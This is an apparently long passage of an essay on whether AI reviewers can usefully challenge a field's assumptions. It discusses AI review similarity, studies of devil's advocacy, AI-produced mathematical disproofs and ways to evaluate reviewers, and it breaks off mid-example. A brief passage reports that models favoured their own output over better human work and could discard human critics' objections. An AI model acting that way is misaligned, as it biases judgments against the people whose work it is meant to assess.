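The third test is unfair to objections about values. If a critic thinks a charity should care more about preventing deaths than about raising incomes, no measurement will settle the disagreement. As Duhem argued, a single observation seldom settles a question of fact completely either. A reasonable test asks only for an observation that would make the critic or the author noticeably less confident.

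An objection can pass all three tests and still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that projections of Chinese air pollution were too low. This was specific, important and easy to settle, but the paper had already dealt with it. An objection can also pass without giving a reason to doubt the assumption, which a framework challenge needs.

Putting the three questions in the prompt may not help, because a model that always produces an objection on request will probably also produce an observation on request, such as "further experiments would clarify this". The first test is harder to fake, because somebody else can run it. An editor could remove the names and technical terms from an objection, show it to a colleague along with ten papers, and ask which paper it is about. If the terms were left in, a drug's name could identify the paper even when the objection is empty, as in "the generalisability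 of the flecainide results".

### How alike AI reviews are

Nobody has applied these tests to thousands of reviews, but Baumann and colleagues measured something related to the first. They used all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. Detection software had labelled 15,899, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated.

To compare two reviews, the researchers used an OpenAI model that converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. Treating each list as an arrow, they measured how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

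similarity of *a* and *b* = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Two identical reviews score 1. The researchers averaged this score over pairs of reviews of the same paper to measure how much reviewers agree, and over pairs of reviews of different papers to measure how much reviewers repeat themselves.

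They also ran an experiment on 60 of the papers, in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new reviews with the same prompt.

| Average similarity | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Different papers, real conference reviews | 0.467 (includes AI-assisted) | 0.486 |
| Same paper, experiment | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Different papers, experiment, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Different papers, experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.470 | 0.553 |

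AI reviews were more alike than human reviews in every comparison. In the real reviews, the gap was small (about 4 percent, or 0.29 standard deviations), so many pairs of human reviews were more alike than many AI pairs. But the gap appeared in all 21 of the conference's subject areas, and some of the reviews counted as human had AI help, which would shrink the gap.

The experiment gave much larger gaps, partly because of its design. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that using two models and a single prompt makes reviews more alike. The comparison across papers also sets one model against many human reviewers. Any one person who reviewed 60 papers would repeat some favourite complaints, so the fairest human benchmark would be a set of reviews by one person. The comparison is still relevant to a conference deciding whether to use one model for every submission, because that model would replace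 many different reviewers.

The likeness extends beyond polite summaries to the criticisms. When the researchers kept only the weaknesses and questions, the gap within papers grew from 1.47 to 1.93 standard deviations.

Some of the repetition was word for word. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 13 of the 60 papers (21.7 percent). GPT-5.1's most repeated phrase of this kind, "if not, can you comment on", appeared in its reviews of eight papers (13.3 percent). In the human reviews, no such phrase appeared for even 1 percent of papers. That figure must come from a larger set, since one paper in 60 is 1.7 percent.

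A stock phrase can still introduce a good question. "How does the method handle patients whose hearts are already failing?" might have been a very good one to ask about a heart drug. Baumann and colleagues point out that two reviews can use similar language to make different criticisms, or the reverse, so text similarity is an imperfect measure of similar criticism. Kim and colleagues compared the points themselves and also found that AI reviewers repeated one another more than people did. The two methods have different weaknesses, so AI reviewers probably do repeat one another more, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

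The ratings suggest that many of the objections mattered little even within the review. The models were instructed to keep very high standards and accept only "the best of the best papers". On the ten-point scale, 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. A typical GPT-5.1 review therefore listed the paper's weaknesses, as instructed, and then scored it above the threshold. That can be sensible when the weaknesses are minor, but then most of them don't change the conclusion. Rewriting the papers with an LLM, with no new experiments, raised the AI scores by another 0.45 points on average.

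### People raise empty objections too

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard. In *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students in AI spent 244 hours checking 657 points from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023, before LLM-written reviews became common. They counted a question as misinformed if the paper already answered it, and a claimed weakness as misinformed if it was incorrect or rested on an incorrect premise.

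By this definition, 26.4 percent of the questions (about 38 of 143) and 15.2 percent of the weaknesses (about 78 of 514) were misinformed. An AI reviewer that asks for something already in the paper is making a mistake that human reviewers made in about a quarter of their questions.

These percentages show that an expert reviewer with a sincere opinion can still object to something the paper doesn't say. They don't directly measure how many objections are empty, because a specific, important criticism can be misinformed and an empty one like "Please discuss generalisability" seldom is.

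The method is also useful for framework challenges, because objections have their own assumptions. The students first tried to judge each criticism as a whole and often disagreed, since one criticism can mix true and false premises or depend on an unstated one. So the researchers had an LLM write out all the premises, including the unstated ones, and used a logic program to check that they implied the criticism. The students then judged 1,748 premises one at a time. In the substantial objection to the heart-drug pilot, one unstated premise is that the earlier trials used drugs similar enough to be relevant, and a defender of the pilot might well attack that premise.

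On this evidence, LLMs can't yet take over the judging. The eight models tested in 2025 agreed with the students only moderately, with scores of 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They did better at judging separate premises than whole weaknesses.

### People assigned to disagree

Organisations asked for objections long before LLMs existed. In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate, whose job was to argue against making a candidate a saint. Management researchers later tested the idea on business decisions, usually along with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also has to propose an alternative.

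Early results were encouraging. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of laboratory experiments, favoured devil's advocacy over the "expert" approach, in which people receive a recommendation and nobody argues against it. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later gave a similar summary of past research on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared the two techniques with simple consensus among middle managers. Groups that used either technique made better decisions than the consensus groups, but their members accepted the decisions less readily.

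Those experiments compared assigned dissent with no dissent. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments she ran to compare assigned dissent with genuine dissent.

In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed an injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, choosing from eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000. Everybody started below $150,000. The messages each participant saw from the others had been written in advance. Some participants saw three people agree with them. Others saw one person argue for a high award, using the same arguments either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate.

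Participants then wrote their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting the position they already held. The exercise seems to have helped them practise defending that position.

An obvious reply is that the role-player might not have believed the argument. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this in the second experiment. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. The researchers varied only what the group knew about the accomplice:

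| What the group knew about the accomplice | Result |
|---|---|
| Sincerely disagreed, with no assigned role | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| Devil's advocate, real opinion unknown | No such benefit |
| Devil's advocate who really agreed with the group | No such benefit |
| Devil's advocate who really believed the objection | No such benefit |

The bottom row is surprising. The accomplice believed the objection, the group knew this, and the wording was the same as in the top row, yet being asked to object was enough to remove the benefit.

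The odds calculation explains some of this. A sincere dissenter could have agreed, so the disagreement is itself a sign that something may be wrong, whereas a devil's advocate would have objected to any plan. But the calculation can't explain the bottom row, where the group had the same evidence about the accomplice's real opinion. Nemeth suspects that people treat an assigned critic differently because nobody can persuade "someone who is playing a part".

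Assigned dissent can be better than none and still worse than sincere dissent, so her results don't contradict Schwenk's. She also measured thoughts and solutions to open-ended problems, not whether anyone reached a correct answer.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) also found that real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop people from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everybody already preferred the same option, and in others they disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

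Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate may work best together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used a similar design to study why groups keep putting money into a losing choice. Groups did this less when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. Perhaps the role helped bring the existing disagreement into the discussion.

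### Is a machine's objection sincere?

An AI reviewer told to challenge a paper is in the same position as a devil's advocate, because it would have challenged any other paper too. Whether an LLM can believe an objection is a much harder question, but an editor may not need to answer it. Sincere dissent is informative partly because the dissenter might have agreed, and might still be persuaded. Developers can imitate the first property by letting the model report that it found no assumption worth challenging. To imitate the second, the model must withdraw an objection after a good reply and keep it after an empty one.

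Readers may discount the objection anyway. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested an LLM devil's advocate with 48 people in groups of four. In each group, three "seniors" had reason to prefer a safe option and one "junior" had reason to prefer an ambitious one. The seniors could influence the junior's pay. GPT-4o posted a counterargument about every eight messages. Average satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 out of 7, but the juniors did not feel significantly safer speaking up. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions improved.

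*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study by the same team, with 96 participants. The juniors' safety scores with AI counterarguments are identical to two decimal places in both studies, so the larger one apparently includes the earlier groups and isn't independent confirmation. It adds a version in which the junior could send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own, mixed with counterarguments it had generated.

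| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to speak up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied overall | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI relayed the juniors' opinions to protect them, but this made them feel worse. One junior had expected their opinion to get more recognition if the AI presented it, and was intimidated when it didn't. A senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across the study, about 80 percent of final decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

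This resembles the bottom row of Nemeth's experiment, where a sincere objection lost its force because of how it reached the group. The resemblance is loose, because the AI changed the wording and the seniors didn't know that a colleague was behind some of the messages. Each AI condition also had only about a dozen juniors. Still, an author who already believes that AI reviewers object to everything could easily dismiss a good challenge in the same way.

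The most favourable result comes from a task with a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others didn't, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise, encourage a quiet member or play devil's advocate when the group was agreeing too quickly. It had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer.

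Without AI, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent). With AI, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5 percent), both when the model wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. This is a large improvement from a system with no inside knowledge, and it shows that instructed criticism can be part of something useful.

It is unclear how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the groups received it together with the summaries and the encouragement. Groups with AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, so some of the gain may have come from the AI helping members agree, which is nearly the opposite of what a devil's advocate is meant to do.

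GPT-5 also had an easier task than an AI reviewer does. A vague objection could work because the group already had the missing facts, and "have you considered the other candidates?" might bring them out. An author who reads the same kind of question alone may have nothing to add, so a reviewer who challenges a paper has to supply evidence. The reader can then look up the earlier trials, and it matters much less whether the reviewer was sincere.

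## Can a system trained on a field's literature doubt what the field assumes?

A system trained on a field's literature can doubt the field's assumptions in mathematics, where a proof settles whether an assumption is true. In autumn 2026, an AI system beat a limit on the speed of multiplication that most experts thought unbeatable. The evidence is weaker in other fields. By default, a model tends to repeat a field's official view, and it has needed extra data or pointed instructions to go beyond that view.

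### Why a model might repeat the consensus

An LLM first learns by predicting the next words in human-written texts. If most cardiology papers treat fewer extra heartbeats as a benefit, the model learns to continue a cardiology text as if that were true. Developers then often train it further on human ratings. An expert who shares the assumption will probably give a lower rating to an answer that rejects it, which makes the model less likely to challenge the assumption even if it is false.

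*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) contrasts models shaped by human approval with systems such as AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, which learns from a program that checks its proofs. The program's result doesn't depend on what mathematicians believe. The paper promotes the team's own memory system, but the contrast holds without it.

Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, sees little reason to be confident that LLMs can move beyond an existing framework, though *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) leaves the question open. It describes the objection that LLMs are "stochastic interpolation machines", which recombine what they have read. Recombining the existing ideas of space and time would not have produced special relativity, which required physicists to abandon them. The danger, in this view,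 is that what Kuhn called normal science speeds up, producing a flood of incremental results while real changes of framework become rarer.

Jeannot also worries about lost independence. Science catches mistakes because the people who check a result usually have different training, equipment and incentives from the people who produced it. If copies of one model propose the hypothesis, design the experiment, analyse the data and review the paper, there may be no independent check on a false assumption made at the start. The published result then enters the next model's training data, where it looks like more support for the assumption.

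A field's literature includes work by dissenters, which weakens the argument that a model trained on it can't doubt the field's assumptions. For example, the trials that counted deaths and found no benefit from heart drugs were also published. The argument still predicts what a model will write by default, but the model may be able to raise many more doubts if asked. The model o4-mini, for example, rarely reported faulty premises until it was told to check for them. In the study by Kim and colleagues, about 26 percent of the AI criticisms resembled nothing in the human reviews, so models don't simply repeat what human reviewers say.

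The line between recombining a field's ideas and abandoning its assumptions is also unclear. Much of the mathematics of special relativity was in print before 1905, and part of Einstein's achievement was to interpret it differently.

### What 41 million papers can show

The best-known evidence that AI narrows science comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They used a language model to search the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million papers, published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences, and identified 310,957 that used AI.

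The researchers then turned each paper into an embedding and measured how wide an area each batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered an area 4.63 percent smaller than batches of other papers did. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of about 200 subfields. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, so they had good personal reasons to keep using it.

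This correlation can't show that AI caused the narrowing. AI methods need data, and Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data was a major factor in where scientists used them. The same pattern would appear whether scientists chose well-measured topics and then used AI, or AI drew them to those topics. Since AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, the measured narrowing describes how they differ from other papers, not how much science as a whole has narrowed.

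It is also poor evidence for the argument from training data. The most common methods in these papers included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks that recognise images. Such systems usually learn from a field's measurements rather than its papers, so they can't have absorbed its assumptions from the literature. LLMs arrived late in the period, and Hao and colleagues call their results for those years preliminary.

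Studies can cover many topics and still share an assumption. A hundred studies of a hundred heart drugs could all assume that suppressing extra beats saves lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) overturned that assumption without leaving the same narrow topic.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Topics in physics and mathematics were about as varied after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 as before. Computer science had been narrowing steadily for years. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow faster after 2022, but much of that change came from standard passages about licences and contributors, and most of it disappeared when the researchers filtered out 105 stock terms. Because the comparison covers all papers, it could miss a change among the heaviest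 users of AI.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that AI widened research in one area. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins with known structures. This fits the explanation that scientists choose topics that have data, because AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none.

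### Other fields, and no career to protect

Jeannot's essay also contains a good reply to its own argument. LLMs are trained on text from every discipline, which may include a field that rejected an assumption long ago. Suppose researchers in one field treat the scores of pupils in the same classroom as independent, while those in another routinely correct for the shared teacher. A model trained on both literatures can challenge the first field's assumption just by recognizing that the second field's correction applies.

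A mathematical result from May 2026 shows how useful this breadth can be. The problem is to arrange dots on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly an inch apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates it with nine dots, which form eight such pairs in a straight line and twelve in a three-by-three grid. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that a more closely spaced grid was the best arrangement for large numbers of dots. An OpenAI model disproved his conjecture with tools from algebraic number theory, a different branch of mathematics. According to Jeannot, nobody had thought to apply them.

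The reply doesn't help with an assumption that every field shares. It also carries a risk, because an outsider's standard can be better than the local one but can also be unsuited to the field. GPT-5.2, for example, objected to CERN's customs without giving a reason to think that they cause errors.

Models also have no career at stake. *The Thrill of Surprise*, a project page from the University of Chicago, says local incentives push scientists to optimise what they already know. A young cardiologist who questioned the suppression hypothesis might have worried about grants, and in Holman's account a conference chair with industry support kept the question off the agenda. However, training on approval gives an AI reviewer something like an incentive to agree, and its developer has customers to please, so the field's opinions can still influence it.

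### Making unwritten rules explicit

A model might also help people see the unstated rules they follow. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this on peer review in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code*, using 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, mostly in computer science.

They first asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, what makes one paper stronger than another, without showing it any papers. They repeated this until they had 5,000 answers. Then they worked from pairs of papers in which human reviewers had scored one clearly higher than the other:

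1. The model read summaries of 50 pairs and proposed five explanations for the higher scores.
2. It tested each explanation on the whole sample, which had 5,000 pairs in the main experiment.
3. The researchers gave it 50 pairs that none of its explanations fitted, and asked for five new ones.
4. They repeated this until fewer than 5 percent of the pairs remained unexplained.

Four rounds produced 20 explanations, which covered 97 percent of the pairs. The researchers compared the explanations with the model's first answers and with human reviewers' comments. The table shows the five explanations that gained the most weight after the model saw papers, and the five that lost the most.

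| Share of attention | Five biggest gains, such as storytelling | Five biggest losses, such as rigour |
|---|---|---|
| Model, before seeing papers | 15% | 68% |
| Human reviewers' comments | 21% | 50% |
| Model, explaining the actual scores | 61% | 17% |

The qualities that human reviewers mentioned often tended to be ones the model also named often before seeing papers (a correlation of 0.49). How often reviewers mentioned a quality was weakly and negatively correlated with how many pairs it explained (−0.14). Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers talk about rigour but also reward, without saying so, a good story and a paper's connections to other work.

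That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, most importantly because nobody asked the reviewers for their private reasons. The correlations appear to cover only the 20 explanations, and in so small a sample −0.14 is too close to zero to show that reviewers avoid mentioning what they reward. The model also judged whether its own explanations fitted, and "tells a better story" is vague enough to fit many pairs. It worked from summaries, where a story is easier to see than a flaw in a proof, although the researchers report that judgments from full papers agreed closely.

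The experiment supports both sides of the argument. When asked without any examples, the model repeated the official standards of science even more closely than human reviewers did, as the argument from training data predicts. It moved away from them after seeing real decisions and having to explain the cases its first ideas missed. An AI reviewer that reads one paper at a time gets neither kind of help. Stating a hidden rule is also only the first part of a framework challenge, since the model still has to give a reason to think the rule is bad.

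### A limit that was supposed to be final

Schoolchildren multiply two numbers by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other. For two numbers of *n* digits, that takes about *n*² small multiplications, so doubling the length quadruples the work. In 1960 a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, overturned the expert belief that no method could do fundamentally better. Scientific American illustrates the idea with 12 × 34. The usual method needs four products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's needs only three:

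1 × 3 = 3

2 × 4 = 8

(1 + 2) × (3 + 4) − 3 − 8 = 10

These give the hundreds, the ones and the tens, which add up to 300 + 8 + 100 = 408. Saving one multiplication in four hardly matters here, but with long numbers the method can repeat the saving at every stage.

In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two *n*-digit numbers in about *n* log *n* operations. With their method, according to Science News' *Mathematicians may have found the fastest way to multiply huge numbers*, doubling the number of digits slightly more than doubles the work. Most experts believed this was the best possible speed.

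In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs fewer steps, roughly:

*n* × (log *n*)^(1 − ε)

Here ε is a positive number. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, gives its first value as 2⁻¹⁸², which is far too small to speed up any real computer. Harvey still considered the improvement enormous, because all the human progress between 1971 and 2019 had removed a factor of log log *n*, and for large enough numbers even a tiny power of log *n* is bigger than that. Harvey wrote that most of OpenAI's other new results "were at least supposed to be true", and that this one was not supposed to be.

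Harvey had wanted a version in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Within days, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, reported that outside contributors had completed one and raised ε to 2⁻¹⁴·³⁸, about one part in 21,000.

Gasarch, who wrote that post, suggests that experts had been so confident because *n* log *n* was a pretty enough answer to look final. People had already made the same mistake with one version of the problem of finding the shortest round trip. Some had thought that no fast method could guarantee better than 1.5 times the shortest length, until three researchers beat that in 2020 by about 1 part in 10³⁶. Gasarch then half-jokingly judged another of OpenAI's results by the same standard of prettiness, a new bound with the exponent 2.25 for multiplying tables of numbers.

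The AI system therefore overturned a belief that the literature had repeated for years, so it can do more than repeat the consensus. It did this using the field's existing methods, since the new algorithm builds directly on the one by Harvey and van der Hoeven. Experts already had the right methods but had misjudged what they could achieve with them.

### A shape with no short route

The second case concerns linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan within a set of limits. A bakery might want the most profitable mix of bread and cakes that its flour, ovens and staff allow. Each limit rules out some plans, and the rest form a shape with flat sides and corners. If a best plan exists, there is usually one at a corner, and the simplex method, a standard technique, searches for it by moving along the edges from corner to corner.

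Hirsch asked whether such a walk, along the edges between any two corners, can always be done in a number of edges equal to the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and three edges are enough to connect any two of its corners. In 2010 Francisco Santos disproved the general claim with a shape that needs about 5 percent more edges. Mathematicians then concentrated on the weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows much longer walks as long as their length grows no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of sides and dimensions.

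According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the number of edges on the shortest route between any two corners of a convex, flat-sided shape, in any number of dimensions, is at most some fixed power of the shape's number of sides. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a disproof produced by AI. It shows that, whatever power is chosen, some shape has two corners whose shortest route exceeds that limit. The proof was checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

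This was a major result, but it didn't overturn a consensus. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers had expected the conjecture to be true, some had expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way.

Huiberts also raises an objection that is closer to a framework challenge than anything in the disproof. Real software uses tricks such as slightly shifting the limits, so it doesn't walk exactly from corner to corner. Huiberts's own recent work had already shown that versions of the simplex method with such shifts run in polynomial time. Huiberts calls the length of the walk "a gross oversimplification" as a model of the method. The AI system answered the question mathematicians had asked, and a human expert explained why the answer matters little to anyone who uses the software. Perhaps a model could have produced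 the same objection if prompted, but the proof isn't evidence either way.

### What a checker makes possible

Suppose an accepted belief is false, and each independent attempt to refute it has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding. These numbers are invented. After 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

A proof checker can reject failed attempts, so a model that is nearly always wrong can still overturn the belief. Without a checker, the same effort produces 5,000 objections, of which about five are right, and nobody can quickly tell which five. Testing the suppression hypothesis took a large trial, and no one could have run such a trial for every doubt about heart drugs.

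The mathematical cases also leave out the first step of a framework challenge, finding the assumption. Kalai had publicly invited people to attack the Hirsch problem, and whether anyone could beat *n* log *n* was a known open question. But the reading-app company never wrote down its assumption that faster reading means better comprehension.

Another result from October comes closer to challenging the assumptions that studies depend on. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Roughly, the hypothesis is that every method for solving a certain kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially longer, in the worst case, as the puzzle grows. Computer scientists have used it to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, and those arguments lose their support if it is false. But researchers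 who relied on the hypothesis usually named it in their theorems, so a model didn't need to uncover a hidden assumption.

### Work without an answer key

Most research can't be checked mechanically, as a formal proof can. Epoch AI, a group that researches progress in AI, tested leading models on the kind of work it does. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

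Relying on a model's first answer is especially harmful when looking for a bad assumption, because that answer is likely to reflect the consensus most strongly. In the experiment by Bao and colleagues, the more revealing explanations came in later rounds, after the researchers had asked for something different.

The contrast with mathematics is partly due to comparing different models. Harvey described the system behind the multiplication result as unreleased, and it may be stronger than those Epoch tested. Epoch also tested models on the kind of work it does itself, not on challenging a framework. Its results show that leading models still have habits that would get in the way of such challenges, but not that models can't make them.

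The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If one model writes objections and another with the same preference decides which to keep, the second could discard a human critic's better objection and keep a familiar one written by a model like itself.

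## What evaluation would show that challenging assumptions adds something?

The evaluation should test whether researchers make better decisions when AI challenges their assumptions than when it gives them the same amount of error-checking. Error-checking is the right comparison because AI systems already do it cheaply, and because almost any careful criticism probably helps a little. The amount has to be equal because ten comments might help more than five, whatever they are about.

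For the reading-app company, the decision might be whether to test comprehension before selling the app to schools. A good evaluation would show whether the challenge changes the company's plan and whether the change turns out to be right. Planted-flaw tests can't do this for an assumption that a whole field wrongly shares, because nobody would put it in the answer key. Evaluators could instead ask experts, use automatic scores, revisit old cases with known outcomes, or wait for new results.

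### Asking experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The proposals had no results yet, so a judge had to decide whether the question mattered and whether the plan was likely to work.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first they agreed hardly more often than chance:

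| Scores used | How often other researchers had the same preference |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, any level of confidence | 53% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
| After discussion, strong confidence, at least two points apart out of five | 83% |

The last row is based on fewer than 20 pairs of proposals. To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals on different topics, which gave them a benchmark of 92 pairs. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the benchmark's answer key 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with it 60 percent of the time, the best result of 19 models. The other 18 all scored close enough to 50 percent that guessing could explain their results.

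Even 60 percent is weak evidence of judgment. On 92 pairs, a model that only guessed could easily score 45 or 55 percent, and the best of 19 such models might well get close to 60. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, since its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it reached 58 percent when it rated proposals one at a time.

The test may also have given the researchers and Fable 5 too little to work with. A commenter on *TASTE* at LessWrong, a discussion site, calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and added that Fable 5 did very little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. In ten minutes, a reviewer of the heart-drug pilot would probably not have found the earlier trials that counted deaths.

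Even a perfect score would show only that a model agrees with these researchers. Baig and colleagues recorded the paired discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17 percent of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, and removing such disagreements makes sense. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Many of those disagreements probably concern framework assumptions.

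Baig and colleagues had a good reason to select for agreement, since a benchmark with arbitrary answers would measure nothing. But researchers are probably less confident about contested questions, so keeping only confident scores likely removes many cases where someone doubts an assumption that others accept.

Other evaluations also select for agreement. *SCHOLAREVAL* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) used 117 research ideas from four fields to measure how many of the points in expert reviews an AI system also raised. It included only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed about the quality of the work. The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal*, a plan for comparing AI and human evaluations of research, acknowledges that even good expert reviews are "not a 'ground truth'". The plan partly addresses this by focusing on criticisms that several experts raised, particularly those the paper's authors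 agreed with. An author's agreement is good evidence that a criticism found a real error. But requiring it for framework challenges would exclude every case in which the author still believes the assumption.

Adding more experts from the same field can make this worse. Suppose that 90 percent of cardiologists (an invented figure) wrongly believe that suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives and will mark any challenge to that belief as a mistake.

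| Who decides | Chance that the correct challenge passes |
|---|---|
| One cardiologist | 10% |
| A majority of three | 3% |
| A majority of nine | Less than 0.1% |

Averaging over more raters reduces random mistakes, but here the raters share the same mistake, so a larger panel is more likely to reject the correct challenge.

The obvious remedy is to add raters from outside the framework. For the heart-drug pilot, these might be a statistician, an epidemiologist and a doctor from another specialty. But outsiders may approve objections that ignore a field's customs and the reasons for them, so the two groups should answer different questions. Cardiologists could say whether the pilot depends on the assumption, whether anyone has tested it, and whether the critic has described the earlier trials correctly. The outsiders could then judge whether those trials are a good reason for doubt. A cardiologist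 could overrule them by citing evidence, but not by saying that everyone in the field uses this end point.

Evaluators should report the verdicts of insiders and outsiders separately instead of averaging them. A challenge that outsiders accept and insiders reject may still be wrong, but later results could settle it. Outside raters don't help when they share the assumption being challenged.

### Scoring reviews automatically

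Expert time is expensive, so many researchers have an LLM score the reviews instead. That works only if the scores depend on a review's content and not on how well it is written. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 such metrics, all meant to measure content. The test used 674 human reviews from two machine-learning conferences and 4,044 versions that LLMs had reworded without changing the judgments or arguments. People who checked a sample of 50 pairs said 94 percent of the time that both versions would give an author equivalent feedback.

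With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 23 of the 29 metrics gave the reworded reviews significantly different scores. These are a few of the 29, from four sets of metrics:

| Metric | Scale | Average change after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (RottenReviews) | 0 to 100 | +5.57 |
| Comprehensiveness (RottenReviews) | 0 to 5 | +0.38 |
| Finding gaps in logic (ReviewEval) | 0 to 1 | +0.05 |
| Depth of analysis (ScholarPeer) | 1 to 10 | −1.19 |
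| Actionability (ReviewEval) | 0 to 1 | +0.001 |

Some of these changes are small, but the differences between two good reviewers may be small too. In three of the four sets, rewording mostly raised the scores. A comparison using those metrics could therefore favour AI reviewers over human ones just for writing more smoothly. ScholarPeer, which compares each review with a human-written one, gave the reworded versions lower scores.

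Only six metrics met the researchers' standard for stability, and a second judge model classified three of those six differently. The six measured fairly concrete things, such as how many insights a review contains or whether it criticises the methods. Broad qualities such as depth, which come closest to what challenging a framework requires, were among the least stable.

Stability isn't enough either, because a metric that gave every review the same score would be perfectly stable. A useful metric also has to give a lower score when a challenge loses its substance. Here are three versions of the comment on the heart-drug pilot, written as an illustration:

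> *Original.* Earlier trials of such drugs found no significant survival benefit, so a placebo-controlled trial should count deaths before doctors treat people without symptoms.

> *Reworded*
>
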